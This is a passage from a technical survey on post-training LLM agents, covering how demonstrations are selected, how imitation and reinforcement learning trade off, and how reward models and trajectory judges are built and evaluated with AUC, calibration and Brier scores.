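Many projects take their demonstrations from a stronger model, which is cheaper than paying people and can supply skills the policy lacks. Yang and colleagues used a much larger model from the same family as their web agent. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to generate demonstrations for Llama 3.1 8B.

A stronger model can be hard to imitate, though. *Plan Before Search* (2026), a study of search agents that plan before they query, reports that trajectories from a 72-billion-parameter model could destabilise later reinforcement learning even when their structure was valid. Trajectories from a small seed model avoided the problem, which the paper attributes to the policies being able to reproduce them reliably. A large difference in size can't be the whole cause, because both web agents above learned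 from much larger models and then improved with reinforcement learning. Each agent came from the same model family as its teacher, and the two may have written in similar ways, which could have made imitation easier.

The demonstrator's failures also leave gaps in the training data. WorkArena is a benchmark of 33 office tasks, such as ordering hardware through a company catalogue. Vattikonda and colleagues' agents never solved 14 of them, even after both training stages. The team attributed this to the demonstrator's limits and to rewards too rare to learn from. More attempts by the same demonstrator would probably add little on such tasks, so a developer may need demonstrations from a different model or a person.

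### From 292,000 tasks to 412 demonstrations

Yang and colleagues began by filtering the tasks. Besides those that overlapped with benchmarks or relied on unstable websites, they removed subtasks split off from longer requests. To remove near-duplicates, they embedded each instruction as a vector and dropped any task whose similarity to one already kept exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 0.99 for the demonstrations, which removes little more than rewordings of the same request, and 15,601 tasks remained. It was a stricter 0.95 for the reinforcement-learning tasks, which left about 2,200.

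The demonstrator attempted each of the 15,601 tasks four times, producing about 62,400 trajectories. Repeated attempts give hard tasks a better chance of entering the set. If the demonstrator succeeds at a task 20% of the time, four attempts have a 59% chance of producing at least one success. GPT-4.1 then judged each attempt from its final answer, history and screenshots.

A judge's mistakes do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real successes and 10% of failures. About 7% of the attempts it accepts will be failures on a task that the demonstrator solves 60% of the time, but half will be failures on a task that the demonstrator solves 10% of the time. Anyone with limited time to check demonstrations by hand should therefore start with the tasks on which the judge accepted only one attempt.

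For each task, Yang and colleagues kept the accepted attempt with the fewest steps and broke ties by the total length of the model's responses. With the cap on tasks per site, the final 412 trajectories averaged about six for each of the 70 websites. For the 8-billion-parameter agent, they added 500 trajectories from another part of WebGym's collection.

Keeping the shortest successful demonstration removes pointless clicks and detours that the policy would otherwise learn to copy. It also tends to remove examples of recovery from a wrong turn, and it could favour a false success in which the demonstrator stopped early with an answer that only looked right. Yang and colleagues report no comparison with another selection rule, so it is unclear how much this rule contributed.

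### Short and varied demonstrations

Choosing short demonstrations can hurt performance after reinforcement learning when it changes which tasks the policy sees. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on worked mathematics solutions, followed by reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. Models trained on the shortest solutions in the dataset improved quickly during imitation, but after reinforcement learning they often performed worse than models trained on solutions of varying lengths. The short solutions were close to what the models already wrote, so the models learned them easily but gained less from them.

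Yang and colleagues' rule is safer because it compares attempts at the same task. A request whose best attempt took 14 steps stays in their set, whereas a rule that picked the shortest trajectories overall would drop it.

Variety in behaviour also matters. For the mathematics agent ASTER, a warm-up on demonstrations with only one or two tool calls did no better than no warm-up. *Behavior Injection* (Cen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds exploratory behaviour to the demonstrations, and behaviour that uses what the model already knows. Its analysis of why models respond so differently to reinforcement learning identifies two conditions: the success rate on practice tasks must be informative, and training on one example must affect performance on others. Kang and colleagues note that models trained on these exploratory examples scored lower after imitation and higher after reinforcement learning,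 so a developer who compared only the scores after imitation would have rejected them.

### More imitation and a lower finish

Yang and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to four versions of their 4-billion-parameter agent. The first had no warm-up, the second had made one pass over the 412 demonstrations, the third had made three passes (the default), and the fourth had made three passes over about 1,900 demonstrations. All three warm-ups beat no warm-up, but the agent with 1,900 demonstrations started fairly strong, levelled off early, and finished below the default.

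This comparison varies more than the amount of imitation. The same demonstrator produced the larger set, but the team selected it less strictly and from a broader range of tasks, so the weaker final result could come from the extra demonstrations, their lower quality or both. The reinforcement-learning recipe may also have suited some starting models better than others. Vattikonda and colleagues found that the best settings change with the amount of imitation. In their experiments, the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count, worked best above 0.9 after little or no imitation and at about 0.5 after a lot.

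Kang and colleagues tested the number of passes separately from the choice of examples. Eight passes over the same data scored better than two after imitation but worse after reinforcement learning. For Mistral-NeMo-12B, the score after imitation rose for up to four passes, but the score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Some repetition did help, since in most of their experiments two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

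Other work found that a stronger warm-up still led to a stronger final model. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025), each additional warm-up pass reduced a data-analysis agent's gain from reinforcement learning, but agents that started higher still tended to finish higher. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sets of between about 1,000 and 889,000 mathematics solutions. Larger sets raised the level the model could eventually reach after reinforcement learning, although the team estimated that level by extending fitted curves and did not train every model until it stopped improving. They recommend switching to reinforcement learning once the loss on held-out solutions has flattened or only just begun to rise.

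Distinguishing new demonstrations from repeated ones resolves much of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues' larger sets contained hundreds of thousands of different solutions, while Kang and colleagues' clearest failures came from training repeatedly on the same demonstrations. Yang and colleagues' result is the exception, since their larger set consisted of new trajectories, but the looser selection is a plausible cause.

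### Predicting the final result

Running reinforcement learning from every candidate checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Kang and colleagues looked for measurements that could rank the candidates beforehand. In one setting with Llama3-8B, the scores after imitation explained only 43% of the variation in final results ($R^2 = 0.43$). They tried two other measurements.

The first was the loss on held-out demonstrations. When a model makes many passes over the same data, this loss eventually rises even though the success rate is still improving, which is a sign that the model is memorising its examples. The second was pass@k with a large $k$. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, an unbiased estimate is

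$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\,\right],$$

where the average runs over tasks and the fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all failures. Kang and colleagues used 256 attempts and $k=64$. A task solved in 4 of 256 attempts contributes 0.016 to pass@1 but 0.69 to pass@64. The larger $k$ therefore picks up tasks that the policy solves rarely, which are the ones where reinforcement learning has the most to gain.

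To test the predictors, the team fitted a straight line to half the models and used it to predict the final results of the other half. The table gives the average $R^2$ over 100 random splits.

| What differed between the models | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and number of passes | Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Amount of data and number of passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
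| Which examples were chosen | Llama3-8B | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Which examples were chosen | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Some of these figures are uncertain (the 0.57 for Mistral's pass@64 has a standard error of 0.32), but both alternatives also ranked the models better than pass@1 did. The held-out loss has no entries in the lower rows because each dataset had its own kind of solution, so the losses were not comparable. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every model on the same 199 held-out solutions, and found that the lowest loss reached during imitation predicted the final level well.

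Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another, then ranking the rest by pass@k. To predict the final score as well, a developer can run reinforcement learning from a few checkpoints and fit a line to the results. None of this helped much with Qwen3-4B, whose final results barely depended on the amount of demonstration data used in fine-tuning.

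Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a case where pass@64 did not predict performance during reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for between 1 and 5.8 epochs on 5,000 problems, then ran reinforcement learning with unit tests as the reward. With more epochs, pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose from 0.151 to 0.187, while the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning fell from 0.806 to 0.481. Pass@64 stayed between 0.897 and 0.932 throughout. It could vary little because there were only 40 evaluation problems and nearly all of them were solvable in 64 attempts.

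A better signal was *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a).$$

In the coding model, average entropy fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats as the number of passes grew. For comparison, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Entropy was only a rough guide to how well a checkpoint would do in reinforcement learning. The checkpoint with 3.8 passes had slightly higher entropy than the one with 1.9 but did clearly worse.

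Aphale and Liu repeated the experiment with a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Entropy also fell, from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, but all four checkpoints finished close together. This model solved at least 35% of attempts from the start, so most groups of eight contained both successes and failures. When the success rate drops to 8.3%, half of all groups give no signal, and the Qwen model with the most passes fell below that rate early in reinforcement learning. Low entropy is therefore more worrying in a policy that rarely succeeds. The Qwen runs were fragile in general, since pass@10 fell over reinforcement learning at all five depths.

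### Three explanations for the harm

Researchers have blamed drift from the base model, a loss of *plasticity* (the ability to keep learning) and large updates on unlikely tokens when supervised fine-tuning leaves a model harder to improve with reinforcement learning. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, argue that drift is the cause. In their mathematics experiments, policies moved too far from the base model before showing ordinary signs of overfitting, and the checkpoint with the highest score was often not the best one for starting reinforcement learning. Stopping fine-tuning when the model's outputs were most diverse gave better final results. They measured diversity by entropy and by self-BLEU, which compares the wording of several outputs from the same model.

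Two other studies link drift to the loss of older skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, determines how much a model forgets. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning could restore lost skills on unfamiliar problems, but only when it started from checkpoints between steps 420 and 1,200 of fine-tuning. Forgetting is different from learning poorly in the next stage, so these results support the drift account only indirectly.

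The case for lost plasticity comes from *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared models fine-tuned for 2 and 32 passes over the same mathematics data. The two models scored almost the same on MATH-500 (15.2 and 15.8), but entropy was 0.184 nats after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. If every token were a choice between two options, the first model would pick the less likely one about 4.5% of the time and the second about 0.4%. During reinforcement learning, the overtrained model had larger gradients, yet its weights changed less and its scores rose less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long fine-tuning had left it in a sharp region of parameter space, where optimisation is difficult.

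*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* (2026) finds that demonstrated tokens with low probability under the policy cause most of the damage to prior knowledge. The imitation loss gives its largest updates where that probability is small, so a token at 0.1% gets about ten times as strong a push as one at 90%. The paper uses clipping to limit how much any one token can change the policy in a single update. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, clipping reduced forgetting on unfamiliar tasks by 11.54% and improved final results after reinforcement learning by 7.09% across agent benchmarks. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which also restricts updates during imitation, reports a similar pattern in mathematics. Its policy kept a higher entropy and improved slowly at first in reinforcement learning, then overtook one that had received standard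 fine-tuning.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, narrow the problem to unlikely tokens where the model assigns a high probability to a different token. A product name may be unlikely only because many names were possible, so learning it doesn't conflict with what the model has already learned. But if a model almost always scrolls before clicking, training it to imitate a demonstrator who clicks at once works against an established behavior.

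Liu and colleagues' experiments offer a partial test of these explanations, because they include one remedy aimed at unlikely tokens and another aimed at drift. The first trains with a loss that gives unlikely tokens less weight. The second repairs the overtrained model by averaging its weights with those of the base model,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,\theta_{\text{overtrained}} + 0.5\,\theta_{\text{base}},$$

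and then resets a small share of neurons, those most responsible for overconfident predictions, to their original values. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 10.8 | 20.0 |
| 32 passes | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Less weight on unlikely tokens | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 8.1 | 19.7 |

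Going from 2 passes to 32 lowered the score after reinforcement learning by 2.5 points. Reducing the weight of unlikely tokens recovered 0.8 of those points, and the repair recovered 2.2. Most of the repair's gain came from averaging the model weights, since this reached 19.3 without the neuron reset. Distance from the base model therefore seems to matter more here than unlikely tokens, but averaging also restores entropy, so the experiment can't separate the effect of drift from that of overconfidence.

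Drift from the base model doesn't explain everything, either. Ding and colleagues' models reached higher final performance after training on hundreds of thousands of new solutions, which presumably moved them far from their base model. A policy can drift because it is learning or because it is memorising, and only the held-out loss distinguishes the two.

Yang and colleagues provide evidence from an agent that was imitating itself. Starting from their default warm-up, they let the agent attempt tasks online and trained it to imitate its own successful attempts. Its evaluation success rate fell steadily to below 30%, while the agent trained with reinforcement learning from the same start rose above 50%. Unlikely tokens are a poor explanation for this decline, because the agent had produced every token itself. More plausible causes are the lack of any push away from failures and the repeated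 narrowing onto a few ways of succeeding. (The imitation run also kept tasks on which every attempt had the same outcome, which the reinforcement-learning run discarded.)

The choice of demonstrator still matters. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that stronger fine-tuned models could perform worse after reinforcement learning than weaker ones, and attributed this to the mismatch between the demonstrations and the policy's own attempts. The three explanations are best seen as parts of one process, in which unlikely tokens and repeated passes both cause the policy to drift, and a policy that has drifted into overconfidence learns less from reward.

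The evidence is thinner for agents than for mathematics. Liu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to serve simulated customers. After reinforcement learning, the heavily fine-tuned version scored lower than the moderately fine-tuned one on retail tasks (70.3 against 78.3) but higher on airline tasks (19.9 against 16.1). Agent developers also normally use far fewer than thirty-two passes, so the effect of going from three passes to five, say, is probably much smaller.

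### Dividing the compute

Imitation and reinforcement learning also compete for the same compute. Vattikonda and colleagues measured this trade-off on 30 MiniWoB++ web tasks that take two to five steps. They saved checkpoints at regular intervals during imitation and started reinforcement learning from each, using a task-completion reward from the environment rather than a learned model. The compute counted for imitation included all the large model's attempts, even the failed ones that went unused. Because the settings interact, the team ran 1,370 configurations and repeatedly resampled the results to estimate which choices were reliably better.

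Switching to reinforcement learning early, but not at the very start, gave the best results for the compute. It matched the best performance of pure imitation with about 6 exaFLOPs instead of 11 (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). The table gives the 8-billion-parameter Llama agent's success rates on new instances of the training tasks.

| Success rate (%) | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
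| Before training | 29.5 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5 | 8.0 |
| Demonstrations only | 55.2 | 28.4 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 67.2 | 35.4 |
| The model that gave the demonstrations | 63.2 | 36.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone achieved nothing on WorkArena, so switching to it very early would probably have wasted most of the budget. On WorkArena tasks the agent had never trained on, adding reinforcement learning raised the score only from 26.4 to 28.8, a difference close to the measurement error.

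The ratio of 6 to 11 is unlikely to carry over exactly to other agents. It counts only arithmetic operations, but reinforcement learning can also involve waiting for live websites and paying for a judge. Longer tasks also increase the resources reinforcement learning needs, because each attempt takes more steps. The method of saving checkpoints throughout the warm-up does carry over, and it makes an earlier checkpoint available if the last turns out to be a poor start.

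### An illustrative choice between two checkpoints

Suppose that a developer has two checkpoints from the same warm-up and 100 practice tasks. The numbers below are invented to show the reasoning.

| | Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved often | 50, at 80% each | 40, at 60% each |
| Tasks solved rarely | none | 40, at 10% each |
| Tasks never solved | 50 | 20 |
| Pass@1 | 40% | 28% |
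| Pass@64 | 50% | 80% |
| Groups of eight with both outcomes | 42 of 100 | 62 of 100 |

The later checkpoint is the better agent before reinforcement learning, but the earlier one has more tasks to learn from and much more room to improve. Let $f$ be the fraction of the gap between pass@1 and pass@64 that reinforcement learning closes. The later checkpoint finishes at $40 + 10f$ per cent and the earlier one at $28 + 52f$, so the earlier one wins if $f$ is above about 0.29. On MATH-500, Liu and colleagues' runs closed 69% of the gap between pass@1 and pass@k from the checkpoint with 2 passes, and 55% from the one with 32. At either rate, the earlier checkpoint is the better choice, unless the budget allows only a very short run.

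A short trial of reinforcement learning from each checkpoint could easily lead to choosing the wrong one. The later checkpoint starts 12 points ahead and might stay ahead for a while. Kang and colleagues also warn that the model that improves fastest early on may not be the best in the end.

The pass@64 figures also depend on an accurate judge. If the judge accepts 5% of failed attempts, a task the policy never solves has a 96% chance of being marked solved at least once in 64 attempts. Measured pass@64 would then be about 98% for the later checkpoint and 99% for the earlier one, and the difference would almost disappear. With $k=4$, the same judge would wrongly count only 19% of the unsolved tasks as solved. A developer without a reliable rule-based check should therefore use a smaller $k$, or read the accepted attempts on tasks with only one or two successes.

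Another reason to use a smaller $k$ is that it requires fewer trajectories. Sixty-four attempts at each of 300 web tasks produce 19,200 trajectories per checkpoint, more than a third of the 54,000 that Yang and colleagues collected in their whole reinforcement-learning run. Eight or sixteen attempts per task would still separate these two checkpoints, since a task solved 10% of the time shows at least one success in 57% of sets of eight attempts and 81% of sets of sixteen.

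## Building a reward model and testing it before use

Developers use a reward model to grade trajectories because reinforcement learning can produce far more of them than people could grade, as it did when Yang and colleagues trained a web agent. The reward model's training data, either comparisons or success labels, determines what its score means and where a developer can safely use it.

### Scores from pairwise preferences

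A reward model fitted to comparisons is usually built like WebGPT's, as a language model that outputs one score instead of token probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one output to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

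where $y_w$ is the output the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores one attempt at the boots request 1.5 and another 0.5. The difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the first attempt, as it does for WebGPT's scores. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers the first attempt and 1.31 if they prefer the second, and the gradient on the two scores is 2.7 times as large in the second case.

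The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same task, so adding 10 to every score for that task would not change it. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Scores of 7 on one task and 3 on another therefore do not show which attempt was better. This is harmless if the algorithm subtracts the average score for each task, but it rules out using the same pass mark for every task. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a public reward model trained on 26 million comparisons. When they converted its scores to probabilities, it predicted 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47.

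Another drawback of comparisons for agents is that they don't record when both attempts failed. If both ended with the wrong boots, one will still win the comparison.

### A yes-or-no verdict on the whole trajectory

For agents, developers more often train a classifier that judges whether an attempt succeeded. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes one for coding agents. Its input is the full record of an attempt to fix a software issue, including every tool call and the final patch, followed by a question about whether the attempt resolved the issue. The model answers with one token, YES or NO. The training loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer, which the team determined by running unit tests on each patch.

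In use, the score is the probability of YES as a share of the two answers:

$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_y}}{e^{\ell_y} + e^{\ell_n}},$$

where $\ell_y$ and $\ell_n$ are the log-probabilities of YES and NO. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.75. A classifier's loss is lowest when its predicted probability equals the actual frequency of success. Its score can therefore mean the same thing on every task, which a Bradley–Terry score can't. The small trained judge for Yang and colleagues' web agent and UI-TARS-2's reward model also assess whole attempts, and a later section covers how they held up.

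A general-purpose model can be very bad at judging trajectories without training. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-Critix*, asked a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge 43,445 coding trajectories. It correctly rejected 51 of the 14,704 failures. Its accuracy was 57%, lower than the 66% it would have scored by accepting everything, partly because almost a tenth of its responses contained no readable verdict.

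Hu and Chong then trained the judge in two stages. First, it learned to imitate explanations that GPT-5.5 wrote after comparing successful and failed attempts at the same issue. They then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that agreed with the unit tests.

| Share of trajectories judged correctly (%) | All | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | 66 | 100 | 0 |
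| Before training | 57 | 85 | 0.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 66 | 67 | 62 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78 | 85 | 64 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the judge was only as accurate overall as one that accepts every attempt, although it now caught most failures. Developers therefore can't learn much from overall accuracy unless they also know the share of successes in the test set. The final judge still accepts 36% of failures, so if the policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, about 79% of the attempts the judge accepts will be failures. The policy can still improve, because a success is more than twice as likely as a failure to earn the reward. But if the accepted failures share a feature, the policy will also learn to produce that feature.

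### Scoring step by step

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, note that agents for graphical interfaces often take 50 to 200 steps before they get any sign of success or failure. A single score at the end doesn't show which click ruined an attempt and which earlier ones were sensible. A *process reward model* scores each step instead.

The first such models learned from steps that people had labelled by hand. Later ones use automatic labels, which come from having a policy restart the task several times from just before a step and several times from just after it. If the restarts from after the step succeed much less often, the step was probably a mistake. Agnihotri and Kapoor used this method to check a model that flags the first error in a mathematics solution. Restarts from before the flagged step succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for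 restarts from after it, while randomly chosen steps made no difference. For an agent, this method requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which a live shop usually can't do after an order.

Unlike scores for finished trajectories, step scores can also help choose actions while an attempt is still running. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to compare possible next actions for a coding agent. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) checks both the whole trajectory and single actions before the agent executes them.

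### Which trajectories to label

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the policy produces, so its training examples should resemble the policy's attempts. Before the run, the closest available examples are those sampled from the warmed-up policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this resemblance matters for single-answer tasks. They trained five reward models on comparison sets in which the share of answers from the starting policy ranged from 0% to 100%. They used a larger, high-quality reward model in place of the true reward.

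A reward model trained entirely on the policy's own answers correctly ranked 66% of new pairs from that policy and 63% of pairs from a general dataset. One trained only on the general dataset correctly ranked 59% of the policy's pairs and 76% of the general pairs. A developer who compared the two on general data, as public leaderboards do, would have picked the one that ranked this policy's answers less accurately.

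Labelled attempts from the warmed-up policy don't cover everything the reward model will have to score, because reinforcement learning changes what the policy does. Suppose the warmed-up shopping agent always filters by clicking, but later learns to filter by editing the page's address. The reward model would then have to score a kind of attempt for which it has no labelled examples.

A reward model's scores carry over to new behaviour better in some cases than in others. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted their reward model on answers from four older models and then froze it. Its scores stayed slightly too low throughout 100 steps of training a new policy. In another run, a harder mix of problems, which the policy mostly failed, was enough to make the scores too high, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct.

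*SeekJudge* (2026) reports that more relevant training examples for the judge improved an agent that edits presentations. The judge uses a regression to produce its final score. When the researchers fitted this regression only to older trajectories, the trained agent succeeded on 36.5% of test tasks. Fitting it to attempts from the reinforcement-learning environments raised this to 38.8%, compared with about 30.4% for a rule-based reward. To guard against over-optimisation, a developer can also keep retraining the reward model as the policy changes, or use a verifier that probes the environment itself, as in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026).

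### Two reward models that tied at picking the best attempt

A popular way to test a reward model is to use it for best-of-n sampling. Shum and colleagues found that this test can miss a weakness that makes reinforcement learning fail. In best-of-n sampling, their early verifiers A and B raised the agent's success rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, the agent improved smoothly with verifier A as the reward, but with verifier B training became unstable and eventually collapsed.

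Two reward models can tie on one test and differ widely on the other. To see how, suppose both score the same six attempts at one task.

| Outcome of the attempt | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Success | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Failure | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Failure | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both models give their highest score to a success, so best-of-six sampling works equally well with either. Reinforcement learning, however, uses all six scores and subtracts their average, which is 0.5 for both models. Training with the steady model then makes every success more likely and every failure less likely. The erratic model's scores have the wrong effect on four of the six attempts, making successes less likely or failures more likely.

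AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) captures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The example has nine pairs of a success and a failure. The steady model orders all nine correctly, for an AUC of 1, and the erratic model orders five correctly, for an AUC of 0.56. Verifiers A and B differed by 0.095 in AUC.

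### Calibration and what it leaves out

Verifier A was also about three times better calibrated. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts trajectories into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the actual success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is a bin, $n$ is the total number of trajectories, $\text{acc}$ is the success rate in the bin and $\text{conf}$ is its average score. Say a reward model gives 50 trajectories a score of 0.9 and another 50 a score of 0.2. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second succeeded, the bins are off by 0.3 and 0, and the ECE is 0.15.

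A model can have a low ECE even if its scores are useless for telling attempts apart. As Agnihotri and Kapoor note, a model that always outputs the average success rate has an ECE of zero. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports this problem in agents that estimate their own chance of success in a simulated household. Training lowered their average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, while 5.7% of steps succeeded. Much of the improvement in ECE came from learning that success was rare.

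Both papers therefore also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Always guessing the success rate $p$ gives a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 when half the attempts succeed, so a useful model should score lower.

A reward model can have a good Brier score and a good AUC and still give the policy nothing to learn from. Suppose that half the tasks are easy and the policy solves them 90% of the time, while it solves the other half 10% of the time. A reward model that detects only task difficulty could give every attempt at an easy task 0.9 and every attempt at a hard one 0.1. Over all the attempts, its ECE would be 0, its Brier score 0.09 and its AUC 0.90. But all attempts at the same task would have the same score, so subtracting the task's average would leave zero for each of them, and the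 policy would learn nothing. Shum and colleagues computed AUC over all 16,000 of their test trajectories together, so their result could partly reflect the model's ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Before training with groups of attempts, a developer should compute AUC separately for each task and average the results.

The same example shows that calibration isn't sufficient. A constant guess at the success rate is perfectly calibrated, yet its expected update is zero. This limits Shum and colleagues' argument for calibration, which is that perfectly calibrated scores give the same expected update as the true outcomes.

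Calibration is also the easier of the two properties to repair. Agnihotri and Kapoor use a Platt fit, which passes the score $p$ through

$$r = \sigma\big(a \ln\tfrac{p}{1-p} + b\big)$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to match a set of labelled examples. About a hundred labels can be enough. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, so the fit can correct overconfidence but can't raise AUC. The two properties can also diverge between judges. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared two judges on 56 graded examples. One ranked them slightly better, while the other's scores were closer to the true reward.

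Verifiers A and B differed in several aspects of their training, so it is hard to tell which property prevented the collapse. Both used 20,000 examples, but A's had two successes for every failure and came from several models and datasets, while B's had four failures for every success and all came from another model's attempts at a single dataset.

Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a cleaner comparison, on mathematics. They gave two judges the same 27-billion-parameter backbone, prompt and calibration procedure, but read out the probabilities differently. On the policy's own answers, the judges had ECEs of 0.074 and 0.141 and similar AUCs of 0.956 and 0.943. The policy trained on the better-calibrated judge scored 76.8% on MATH-500 and the other scored 75.5%, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%. Nearly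 halving the calibration error therefore brought little or no benefit when both judges ordered answers well. On the current evidence, how well a reward model orders answers within a task deserves more weight than its ECE when choosing one for this kind of training.

### What improved SWE-RM

After comparing A and B, Shum and colleagues systematically varied the training data. They collected over 400,000 trajectories from Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept about 100,000 after removing incomplete attempts and broken tool calls. They also dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because unfair tests or vague instructions often caused the failures.

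Best-of-n results improved as the reward model's training set grew to about 25,000 examples, then levelled off. With fewer than 5,000 examples, results could get worse as $n$ grew, because each extra attempt was another chance for a failure to receive a mistakenly high score. Calibration and the separation of successes from failures kept improving up to 100,000 examples, so a developer who watched only best-of-n results would have stopped collecting data too early. A model trained on 500 examples had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.481, seven times that of the model trained on 100,000.

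The next table gives the results of two other experiments, measured on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash. With one attempt per task, this agent solves 51.6% of the 500 real software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

| Training data | AUC | ECE | Success with best of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes per failure | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0 |
| Equal numbers | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8 |
| Two failures per success | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0 |
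| Four failures per success | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6 |
| Eight failures per success | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2 |
| Only Flash's own attempts | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6 |
| Only Claude's attempts | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2 |
| Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6 |

The ratio of successes to failures in the training data affected calibration far more than AUC. This is partly expected, because a classifier trained on eight failures per success learns that success is rare and gives low scores to an agent that succeeds half the time. But that can't fully explain the effect, because two successes per failure also did better than equal numbers. The best ratio may well differ for an agent that solves 10% of its tasks.

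Mixing attempts from the policy and a stronger model gave the best results on all three measures here. For the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max, the mixture had the highest AUC, but Max's own attempts did slightly better on calibration and best-of-32. These results fit with the gap left by labelling only the warmed-up policy's attempts, because a stronger model's trajectories include behaviour that the policy may reach later in training.

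The reward model's maximum input length also had a large effect. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, as in most earlier verifiers, it could score only 12.5% of Max's trajectories, and choosing the best of 32 attempts gave a success rate of 67.4%, barely above the 67.0% for a single attempt. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, it could score 99.5% of trajectories, and the success rate rose to 73.0%. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and the success rate rose to 74.4%. Attempts that are too long to score are often attempts at the hardest tasks.

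### Combining the score with tests

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added the learned score $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, to a reward from unit tests:

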